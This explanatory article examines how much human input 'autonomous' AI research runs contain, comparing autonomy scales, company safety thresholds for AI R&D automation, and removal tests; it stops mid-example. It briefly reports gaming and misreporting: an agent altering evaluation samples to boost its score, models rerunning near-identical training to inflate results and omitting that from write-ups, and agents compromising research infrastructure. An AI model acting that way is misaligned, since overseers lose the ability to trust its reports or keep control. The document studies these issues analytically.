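# How much human involvement an "autonomous" AI research run may contain

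## Research runs, agents and the places where people take part

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable or safer, including choosing a problem, designing a method, writing code, training and testing models, interpreting the results and writing them up. Until a few years ago people did nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share. Companies and university groups publish demonstrations, often labeled "autonomous", in which a system takes research from a question to a written report. In almost all of these demonstrations people did some of the work, such as writing the question, suggesting an idea halfway through, picking the best of many outputs, or building the software that kept the system on track.

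A *model* is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a model that takes a sequence of actions, such as writing and running code, towards a goal. *Scaffolding*, which engineers also call a harness, is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory, workflow and checking steps. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as the system that enables a model to act as an agent. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), written for policy readers, describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its state and resumes work. A *metric* is an automatically computed number that scores a result. A *research run* is one continuous attempt by an AI system to do a piece of research, from receiving the task to delivering the result.

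Companies and governments care about such runs mainly because fully automating AI research might lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the usual reasoning in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is that full automation would massively speed up AI progress and set off an "intelligence explosion". Fortune (2026) reported fears that AI systems would then rapidly outrun people's ability to control them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. It is still working towards an automated researcher, partly because such a system could also work on safety, and it wants a rule requiring itself and its competitors to track their progress in public. It says it has already reached one milestone,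 an automated "research intern" that works under human direction.

Forecasters have mostly tracked progress by extrapolating proxies, such as the computing power used in training or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, because direct evidence on the automation of research was scarce. A demonstration of an autonomous research run seems to provide direct evidence, but its strength depends on what people contributed, and descriptions of these systems are often vague about that. *Agon* (2026), a paper on one large research system, reports that most descriptions call the human a supervisor or collaborator and few define where the research requires human judgement. Anyone offered a demonstration as proof that AI can do research by itself therefore has to ask which human inputs weaken that proof, and by how much.

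### One run from task to report

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research run on optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters. The standard optimizer, AdamW, stores two extra numbers for every parameter. A newer one, Muon, stores only one, a running total of recent gradients (the momentum). It then reshapes each update to be equally strong in every direction (orthogonalization). Muon therefore needs half as much extra memory as AdamW, and the researchers asked whether an agent could use the other half to improve Muon.

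They gave the agent this question, an existing codebase for comparing optimizers, and a set of graphics processors (GPUs). The codebase fixed the test, which was to train a small language model of 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps on a standard collection of web text. The metric was perplexity on text held back from training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

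In the Zimmer framework's usual workflow, the agent first asks clarifying questions about scope and evaluation. It reads the files, writes project instructions for itself and drafts a plan, which a researcher approves or sends back. The agent then works in a loop of eight steps: explore, plan, implement, evaluate, analyse, record, commit (save the change to the version history) and iterate.

The agent began by measuring Muon and AdamW as baselines. It then changed one thing at a time and found two improvements. Normalizing the momentum before orthogonalization lowered perplexity by about 3%, and adding weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, lowered it by about 2%. Together they beat Muon by about 5% and AdamW by about 8%. Although the task allowed the agent to use spare memory, it also looked for a version that needed none, and found one that kept nearly all of the gain (4.8%).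 It searched the literature, found three recent papers with related normalization ideas, and implemented two of them for comparison. The session lasted more than twenty hours and covered more than forty experiments, and nobody intervened. The agent's report gives a goal, hypothesis, method, results and analysis for each experiment.

That makes it an *unassisted run*, meaning one with no human input between start and end, though people may have written the task and built the scaffolding. The result still needs some discounting because roughly two of the five percentage points came from filling a gap in the baseline. Weight decay is a textbook technique, and it helped partly because the codebase that people had supplied implemented Muon without it. Zimmer and colleagues also caution that they tested one architecture on one dataset and could not guarantee that the combination was new, and they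 regard the findings as initial directions to build on.

### Six phases of AI research

A run like this covers only part of what an AI company's researchers do. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in frontier AI research, grouped them into six phases and rated how far current systems automate each task. People can take part in every phase. OpenAI later used the same phases to sort the work its researchers hand to coding agents.

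| Phase | What it covers | How a person can enter | In the optimizer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Sets the question or the computing budget; drops a line of work | People posed the question and allotted the GPUs |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Supplies a starting idea; chooses the metric; approves the plan | People chose the benchmark; the agent proposed the changes to Muon |
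| Build | Code and datasets | Hands over working code; fixes a bug | People supplied the codebase; the agent modified it |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Repairs a computing cluster; halts a run | The agent launched and monitored the experiments |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Spots a flawed result; picks the finding to follow up | The agent compared results and chose the next experiment |
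| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Edits the report; decides whether to publish | The agent wrote the report; people judged that a paper would need more work |

People have given up the least control in the first phase, deciding what to study. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents in every category of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' text. Text volume is a crude measure, since a decision about what to study takes far fewer words than the code that follows. Better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

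Epoch AI itself acknowledges that the list is limited because it describes how people do AI research today, while AI systems might make progress in quite different ways. Some tasks may also disappear. For instance, human researchers write memos summarizing their key takeaways, but agents that communicate in other ways may not need to. An empty box in the table would then be weak evidence of how close full automation is.

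### Six kinds of human involvement

The phases show where in the research process a person took part but not what they contributed, and the contribution matters more for judging a demonstration. A researcher who takes part in the design phase might give the agent its central idea or might only sign a safety form.

*Task specification* is everything that people fix before a run starts: the question, metric, baselines, data, budget and any starting ideas. In the optimizer study it was the question about Muon's spare memory, together with the benchmark. Specifications differ a good deal in how much they give away. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 research systems, most of them in machine learning, and found at least one point of human entry in 21. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that goes from idea to manuscript, started from a topic and a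 code template written by people. Its successor made do with a reduced template. Another system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from an existing paper. The three systems without an entry point are less of an exception than they seem. One of them, Proactive Reviewer, only reviews papers, and another, LLM-AutoSciLab, was tested on a benchmark, which fixes the problems in advance. (A single coder extracted these entries from the papers, so the exact count deserves some caution.)

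*Scaffolding* also comes before the run, and people usually write it. The Zimmer framework includes ten standing rules ("commandments") for the agent, such as changing exactly one variable per experiment. The researchers wrote each rule in response to a failure they had seen. After an agent changed the number of test samples to save time and so improved its score, for example, they forbade the agent to modify the evaluation. Nobody corrected the agent during the twenty-hour optimizer run, but its instructions already contained corrections from earlier work.

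An *intervention* is any human input between the start and the end of a run. Two kinds matter most for the evidence. *Steering* changes the direction of the work, as in "leave the larger models and finish the comparison first." A *hint* supplies research content that the agent did not produce. If a researcher had told the agent to try normalizing the momentum before orthogonalizing it, that hint would have supplied the study's main finding. Restarting a crashed server is an intervention that is neither steering nor a hint. Interventions are common in everyday use. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one.

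*Selection* is human choice among AI outputs, either to report one or to decide what the system pursues next. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent thirty times and publishes the best paper. All thirty runs may have been unassisted, and the log of the published run will not record the other twenty-nine.

*Verification* means checking a finished output without changing it or feeding anything back into the run, as when a mathematician reads an agent's completed proof and confirms that it is correct. The check becomes an intervention if the mathematician tells the agent about a gap and the agent tries again, and it becomes selection if the mathematician reads ten proofs and publishes the one that works.

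The last kind is *approval for safety or legal reasons*, where a person permits, delays or stops work because it might cause harm or break a rule. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down its model-training service, later restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. Such decisions can delay a research programme considerably, but they don't help an agent do the research.

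Approval on research grounds is different, though a log may use the same word for it. The system in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) offers seven modes of human involvement, ranging from fully automatic to requiring a person's approval at every stage. An intermediate mode pauses for quality checks at three points, which are literature screening, experiment design and a final review. A person who rejects three experiment designs and accepts the fourth has steered the run, even if the only word they typed was "rejected".

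### What a person can take over

These inputs do not all weaken a demonstration in the same way, because research requires several abilities and a person can supply one while the machine supplies the rest. Ding and colleagues distinguish four: initiative (selecting the problem or the next action), judgement (deciding whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported), execution (running tools and experiments without approval at each step) and iteration (revising hypotheses based on results). They argue that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement.

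The optimizer study fits that description closely. The agent ran and revised experiments for more than twenty hours and showed some initiative within the task, most clearly when it looked for the version that needed no extra memory. But people had chosen the problem, and they made the final judgement about whether the result was new and worth publishing. The run is good evidence that an agent can carry out a long series of machine-learning experiments unattended, but much weaker evidence that the agent could have found a question worth twenty hours of computing or recognized unaided that its answer was not yet a publishable discovery.

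## What "autonomous" means in level scales and in official milestones

The optimizer run went more than twenty hours without human intervention, but whether it was "autonomous" depends on whose definition is used. Few researchers still treat autonomy as all-or-nothing. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from a grassroots research network called AISLE, reports that recent surveys instead place systems on scales. A typical scale has three levels: a *tool* executes well-defined tasks under direct supervision, an *analyst* works within boundaries that people set, and a *scientist* forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry. Such scales are appealing because they assign a system or milestone to a specific level. However, different scales measure different things, and the AI companies' official milestones use none of them.

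### What raises a system's level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They imagine one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The level then depends on the user's role:

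1. *Operator*: the user plans the work and does most of it, and the agent helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms.
2. *Collaborator*: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's plan or take over its work.
3. *Consultant*: the agent plans and works but asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
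4. *Approver*: the agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a login screen, or needs a signature for a consequential action.
5. *Observer*: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

A low level is not evidence of low ability, because the model is the same at all five levels. A developer can turn an observer-level agent into an approver-level one by making it wait for a person's approval.

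The request does not count as involvement, because the scale defines the user as whoever issues it. The scale therefore excludes the whole task specification, and it also excludes the scaffolding. The user need not be human, either. A chatbot that calls on a specialist medical agent is that agent's user, and an agent could in principle rank only as a collaborator even with no person involved. That makes the scale awkward for measuring *human* involvement in systems built from many agents.

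King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses six levels, from 0 to 5, to track how much of the scientific process people still control. At Level 0, the AI is an ordinary computational tool. At Level 1, it performs one bounded task, and at Level 2, it links several tasks but needs people to keep selecting, approving or passing on information. A Level 3 system closes the loop by choosing and running experiments and updating its model, but people fix the question and the space of possible experiments. At Level 4, it poses subsidiary questions within a broad domain. A Level 5 system identifies important problems and pursues them "without human intervention in the discovery process".

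The upper half of King's scale therefore depends on who chooses the question, a factor the user-role scale does not include. King deliberately excludes the quality of the work and wants capability, reliability and scientific significance reported separately. A Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or wrong results, and an organisation may keep a very capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

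*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, defines five levels. At L0 people do the research alone, and at L1 AI helps with bounded tasks such as literature search. At L2 the AI executes substantial parts of the research while people verify them. At L3 it leads the work and people handle exceptions, and at L4 people are no longer necessary for routine progress, though institutions may still oversee and audit it. The most important boundary is between L2 and L3, and it depends on whether choosing branches, rejecting weak ones and continuing the work still require routine human checking, not on the length of the pipeline. By that standard even The AI Scientist stays at L2, because researchers still have to assess whether its output is valid, new and reproducible. The survey treats L3 and L4 mainly as targets. A drawback of this strict standard is that it puts a coding assistant and an end-to-end research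 pipeline at the same level.

Google DeepMind's scale for mathematics is much more generous. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026; a different Feng) sorts results into three grades. In grade H, people produced the core mathematics and AI made minor contributions. In grade C, both made essential contributions. In grade A, AI generated all the core content "without any essential human intervention". A second axis, from 0 to 4, rates the result's significance. The letter grade depends entirely on who supplied the mathematical ideas. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution, the result is still graded H.

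A result can still receive an A if people posed the question, corrected minor inaccuracies and wrote the paper. The team gave an A to a paper calculating eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry, although mathematicians had posed the questions and written the text. The rule is reasonable for mathematicians, since the proof is the hard part and should determine who gets credit. It is lenient as a measure of whether research can continue without people, because a person still had to notice that the constants were worth calculating.

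### The optimizer run on all four scales

The optimizer run fits two levels on the user-role scale. The Zimmer framework lets a researcher approve the agent's plan or send it back, which is a consultant's role, so the run is level 3 by design. But the agent needed no human help during the run, so its conduct was level 5. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy by design, but their proposed test measures something closer to conduct. Evaluators first run the agent alone. If it misses a preset score, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it reaches that score with the least help.

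On King's scale the run is at Level 3, because people had fixed the question and the benchmark. The agent also pursued a subsidiary question of its own by searching for a version that needed no extra memory. This hints at Level 4, but one such question within one benchmark is hardly a research programme. On the *AutoResearch AI* scale the run is at L2, because people still had to judge the finding, although it ran without routine checking, as an L3 system would. DeepMind's letters apply only by analogy, with "core research content" in place of core mathematics. The run would get an A, because the agent found both improvements itself.

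| Scale | What raises the level | Human input that does not lower it | The optimizer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | The user has less to do during the work | Task specification, scaffolding, choice of which run to report | 3 of 5 by design, 5 of 5 by conduct |
| King | The system takes over more of the process, finally the choice of problem | Scaffolding, choice of which run to report | Level 3 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
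| *AutoResearch AI* | Progress stops depending on routine human checks | Scaffolding, later audit | L2 on a scale of L0 to L4 |
| DeepMind's letters (Feng and colleagues) | AI supplies more of the core ideas | The question, scaffolding, minor corrections, writing, verification | A, the top grade |

The same run ranks at the top of one scale and in the middle of two others, and could rank at either level on the user-role scale, because each scale depends on a different human input. The user-role scale depends on whether a human is available during the run, King's on who chooses the question, *AutoResearch AI*'s on who checks the results, and DeepMind's on who supplies the ideas. The scales disagree most about verification. Human checking of a finished proof doesn't affect DeepMind's grade, whereas *AutoResearch AI* treats dependence on such checks as the main reason to keep a system at a lower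 level. Which approach is right depends on the purpose. Checking is irrelevant to assigning credit, but it matters a lot for research that has to continue unattended, because an unchecked error becomes the starting point of the next project.

On all four scales, a run keeps the same level even if people spent months building the software around the model or published only the one attempt in thirty that worked.

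A single level for a whole project can also hide large differences between its parts. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates the AI's autonomy separately for each task in the model's development, using another scale that runs from L1 to L5. Experimentation and deployment reached L4, where AI plans and iterates independently within objectives that people set. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at L2, where AI follows procedures that people specify, and never rose above L3. The paper concludes that autonomy levels apply to individual tasks rather than to whole workflows.

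In the optimizer study, an agent improved a learning algorithm with no help, which seems to contradict the low rating for algorithm design. The most likely explanation is that Zimmer and colleagues gave the agent a narrow question and a benchmark that provided a clear answer, which a team building a whole model seldom has.

### Definitions with consequences attached

Unlike level scales, which only describe a system, the milestones in company safety frameworks are warning triggers, so their wording determines when a company must act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. Reaching "High" requires stronger security, and reaching "Critical" requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

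Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels for machine-learning research, one for acceleration and one for automation. Each comes with a recommended degree of protection against model theft and a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) before external or high-risk internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold that can be reached in two ways. The measures planned for that threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development inside the company, and risk reports that outside experts review.

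OpenAI has also set itself two goals that trigger no action when met: the research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Sources outside the companies offer less guidance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, lists the automation of AI research among the capabilities that providers should consider. It lets providers define their own risk tiers, so the meaning of "autonomous" there also depends largely on the companies' wording. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went further in March 2024, when participants in Beijing issued a statement proposing a red line against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human involvement. The statement has no legal force, but it is the closest text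 to treaty language on the subject.

These definitions fall into three types. A *role definition* is met when AI can do the job of particular people. A *rate definition* is met when AI progress reaches a certain speed. An *absence definition* is met when a system no longer needs human input.

| Milestone | Key wording | Type | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Role | All research direction |
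| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Role | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | Rate | Anything that does not slow the work too much |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Rate | As above |
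| Google, automation level 1 | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | Role | Direct the teams |
| Anthropic, substitution | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Role | Executive decisions |
| Anthropic, acceleration | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | Rate | Anything that does not slow the work too much |
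| OpenAI, research intern | "well-defined research tasks under human direction" | Role | Choose and define every task |
| OpenAI, automated researcher | "work under human supervision" | Role | Supervise, in some unspecified sense |
| IDAIS-Beijing red line | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Absence | Depends on what counts as assistance |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang complained in 2025 that Anthropic's and DeepMind's frameworks treated autonomy as "a hazy concept", naming complex tasks that a system might complete alone without specifying how much help it would need. They compared an agent that can earn money by itself with one that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve". Someone applying such a framework might judge the second agent safer, though in practice the risks are similar. Both companies have since issued new versions, but the objection still partly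 applies because neither company states how much human input would keep a system below its threshold.

### Replacing a role leaves open who directs it

Role definitions are useful because a company knows what its research engineers do. They are less clear about who directs the system that replaces those engineers. Human involvement is plainest in OpenAI's research intern, whose definition includes human direction. The system may need to do work that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but a person decides that the work is worth doing and defines it well enough to hand over.

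The automated researcher would work under "supervision" instead of "direction", and OpenAI explains neither word. On the user-role scale, supervision could mean anything from a consultant who reshapes each plan to an observer who reads the logs. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI itself promises only a system that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment, enabling iterative improvements". An agent that worked through a list of questions from its managers could fit OpenAI's wording but fall well short of Kahn's description.

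Google's automation level is probably far more demanding, but it concerns "any team", and teams do not work in isolation. If AI replaced one team, the others would still supply the AI with ideas, criticism and working code. Even if AI could replace any single team, it might not be able to replace all of them at once. Somebody above the teams also decides how much computing power each gets and which results go into the next model.

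Anthropic closes the first of these gaps by requiring AI to substitute for the *entire set* of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Since senior scientists supervise junior ones, most day-to-day supervision would also have to be automated. The company could cross this threshold while its executives, who are outside the set, still decide what to scale up or stop.

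Anthropic asks whether its models *would be able* to replace its staff, so it could reach the threshold without dismissing anyone. This is sensible for a warning, which should come before the event, but someone has to estimate that ability from indirect evidence.

Anthropic has already found this difficult with a much lower bar. From March 2025, its policy included a threshold for fully automating *entry-level* AI research. In February 2026, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold that called for a formal case on misalignment risk. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic completely rewrote the policy two weeks later. The threshold in the current version concerns the whole research staff instead, which is a higher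 bar but no less subjective to judge.

The role being replaced may also change. OpenAI's High threshold uses a fixed baseline, what its researchers could do in 2024. The substitution routes at Google and Anthropic have no such date. As agents take over the coding, a research engineer's job shifts toward choosing tasks for agents and checking the results, so a system that could replace an engineer in 2024 might be unable to replace one in 2027.

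### Progress can double with people in the loop

A rate definition avoids arguments about job descriptions by measuring results. Anthropic's version, the most exact, defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would in two. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, and a company that has doubled its rate gets about an 81-fold scaleup in a single year.

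The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than hiring or extra computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the change. This route does not require that people do less.

Suppose a research cycle at a laboratory takes ten weeks, with two for people to choose experiments and judge the results, and eight for coding and running the experiments. If agents cut the eight weeks to two, the cycle takes four weeks and the laboratory completes two and a half times as many cycles a year. People still make every decision they made before, and their share of the cycle time rises from a fifth to a half.

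To go five times as fast, the laboratory would need two-week cycles, and the human part alone would fill them. OpenAI's fivefold threshold therefore puts more pressure on human involvement than Anthropic's twofold one, although people could respond by deciding faster or by deciding while experiments run. (Completed cycles are not the same as progress. Anthropic itself warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate at which AI improves.)

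OpenAI combines heavy use of agents with heavy human involvement. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. People still set the priorities and intervened in many of the longer tasks. OpenAI does not convert these figures into a rate of progress, and it expects the overall pace to lag behind them.

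*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its stock-market prospectus on November 10, 2026 to state that it had reached the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. The determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both expected and observed doublings.

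A day earlier, the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. A company can therefore cross the milestone without showing that any model can do research unaided.

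In its framework, Google likewise expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so the rate is a property of a whole organisation, including its people and scaffolding.

A rate definition can also miss automation that has already happened. If computing power is the main limit on progress, a laboratory could replace every researcher with AI without speeding up its research. OpenAI names computing power as one of the limits on its progress and thinks it may become more important as other limits ease. The possibility of missing such automation is a good reason to use a role definition alongside a rate definition, as all three companies do.

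Timing is another weakness. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold would come too late, because a fivefold speed-up has to last "several months" before it counts, and about three years' worth of progress could accumulate in the meantime. That figure implies a wait of about seven months (5 × 7 = 35 months of progress). A three-month wait would still allow fifteen months of progress before the threshold was met.

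The post's criticism about measurement is harder to answer. OpenAI gives only an example of a "generational improvement", the move from its o1 model to o3, and does not say how many months "several" means. According to the post, self-improvement was also the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

It would have OpenAI halt development when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by the evaluation group METR and judged by an independent body. This trigger would be easier to check and could be met before any acceleration appeared. But because people would have specified the tasks, it would provide little evidence about whether a system could find its own.

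OpenAI's leading indicator, the "superhuman research-scientist agent", is meant to address the problem of lateness. In principle it could be met first, but there is no test for whether it has been met.

### Doing without human input

OpenAI describes its Critical threshold as "fully automated AI R&D", which sounds like a definition based on the absence of human involvement. But its two indicators are a role and a rate, and the arithmetic above shows that a company might reach the rate while people still make decisions in every cycle. Meeting the indicators therefore may not mean that R&D is fully automated.

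The framework does define another capability, "long-range autonomy", by the absence of people. It means carrying out a long sequence of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, for instance, "without being directed by a human". OpenAI lists it as an area for further study, describes it in terms of executing a harmful plan, and doesn't mention research.

Under the IDAIS-Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Improvement here includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The optimizer run was far from violating this rule, since the agent was training a model much weaker than the one it ran on.

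For a stronger system, the wording is ambiguous in two ways. First, "without approval and assistance" could mean lacking either or lacking both. If lacking either is enough, a system that needs a person's signature but no help with the work has crossed the line. If it must lack both, a single click of approval would keep that system from crossing it. Second, the statement does not define assistance. If people who wrote the task and built the scaffolding months earlier count as having assisted, almost no current demonstration crosses the line. If they don't, current demonstrations are much closer to crossing it.

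The Beijing statement is clearer than the company frameworks on one point: it forbids an *ability*. If a developer adds an approval step to an agent, the agent's level on the user-role scale drops immediately, but its abilities stay the same. Under the Beijing wording, the extra step would make no difference if the system could manage without it. Testing that would require removing the people and seeing whether the improvement continued, and data from supervised work cannot substitute for this test.

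## What self-sustaining automated research would require

No company is likely to send its researchers home just to find out whether its AI systems can carry on without them. The available evidence comes mostly from demonstrations, and people cite the same demonstration in support of claims that differ greatly in strength:

1. *Partial automation*: AI can do one part of research, such as writing and debugging code.
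2. *An unassisted run*: AI can take one task to a successful result with no interventions.
3. *Self-sustaining research*: AI research continues over successive cycles, including the choice of new problems, without needing human research input.
4. *Self-acceleration*: each cycle improves the AI researchers enough that later cycles go faster.

Each claim can be true while the next one on the list is false.

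### How the four claims come apart

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents could do much of the work of research but did not complete a successful run. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the flawed design.

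People also helped with the runs by fixing a bug in the scaffolding, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable rewrite. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But when the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding, nearly all the same failures appeared.

The optimizer run was unassisted, but the research was not self-sustaining, since people had to decide what to study next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a more open-ended case, in which agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative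 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. To continue alone, the agents would have needed to discover that limitation and then pick a new problem.

Later cycles also need reliable results from earlier ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers tune a newly trained model for particular skills and behaviour. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had published in a paper the models had not seen. Adjusted for training time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gains and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated near-identical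 training runs so that random variation would raise their scores, although they recognized in their reasoning that this was misleading. Sol omitted the reruns from its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

Self-sustaining research need not accelerate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show this with a toy model that contains no people at all. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, however, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. The outcome depends on how many more:

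| Doubling | AI researchers at work | If each doubling needs 3 times as many papers | If each needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, about 1.1 months |

If each doubling needs *k* times as many papers as the last, it takes *k*/2 times as long, because twice as many researchers are at work. Research therefore speeds up only if *k* is below 2. With *k* = 3, it continues indefinitely without people but keeps slowing down, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". With *k* = 1.5, any number of doublings takes no more than eight months in total, so the model must become unrealistic at some point.

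Eth and Davidson judged from data on past software progress that acceleration was the more likely outcome in their model. They expected fixed computing power and months-long training runs to slow the acceleration, but perhaps not prevent it.

Acceleration does not require self-sustaining research either, since a company can meet Anthropic's and OpenAI's rate thresholds while people still direct the work.

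### Definitions based on removing the people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed the most precise definitions of this kind. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and places it within a broader series of milestones:

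| Milestone | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|
| None yet reached | Output stops |
| Adequacy | Output falls, but not to zero |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AI were gone |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people only get in the way |

Automation has reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a strong program, but it has not even reached adequacy in farming. Cotra points out that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery, but by 100% without people, because nobody would operate the machines. The two losses need not add up to 100%, so a large AI contribution doesn't imply a small human one. In May 2026, for example, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. We can infer a lot from that figure about what Anthropic would lose without Claude, but very little about what Claude could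 do without Anthropic's staff.

Adequacy is the milestone closest to self-sustaining research, because it requires progress without people but sets no minimum speed. When Cotra wrote the post, she thought AI research had probably not reached it. She expected agents left in charge to get stuck and halt progress within weeks. But she was far from certain, and she warned that the milestone could pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research over to systems that could barely manage it.

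For Eth and Davidson, full automation would require a system that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, including those who formulate the research questions. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. This is stricter than self-sustaining research in one respect, since agents that improved small optimizers forever would be self-sustaining but would never produce a successor. Neither definition gives a tolerance like Cotra's 25%, so it is unclear whether a system would qualify if it could do the work only much more slowly or at a much higher cost.

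Self-sufficient AI is a much more demanding idea. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks it is plausible within five to ten years. In a debate with her, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that it might never happen. Much of their disagreement concerns robots and practical know-how, which matter less here. Research could be self-sustaining even if people still made the chips and ran the power stations, as long as they no longer supplied research input.

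### The removal test

Cotra's thought experiment removes everyone at once. A demonstration allows a more practical version, which is to replace one human contribution at a time and measure how much of the result survives:

share surviving = (result with the replacement − baseline) / (result with the human contribution − baseline)

Suppose an agent working on an optimizer proposes four ideas and a person picks one to pursue. The ideas would improve the baseline by 5%, 1%, −1% and −1%, and the person picks the best. There are three ways to replace that choice:

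- *Nothing.* The agent has to pursue all four ideas. It still finds the 5% improvement, so the whole result survives, but at four times the computing cost. If the budget covers only one idea, the run stops.
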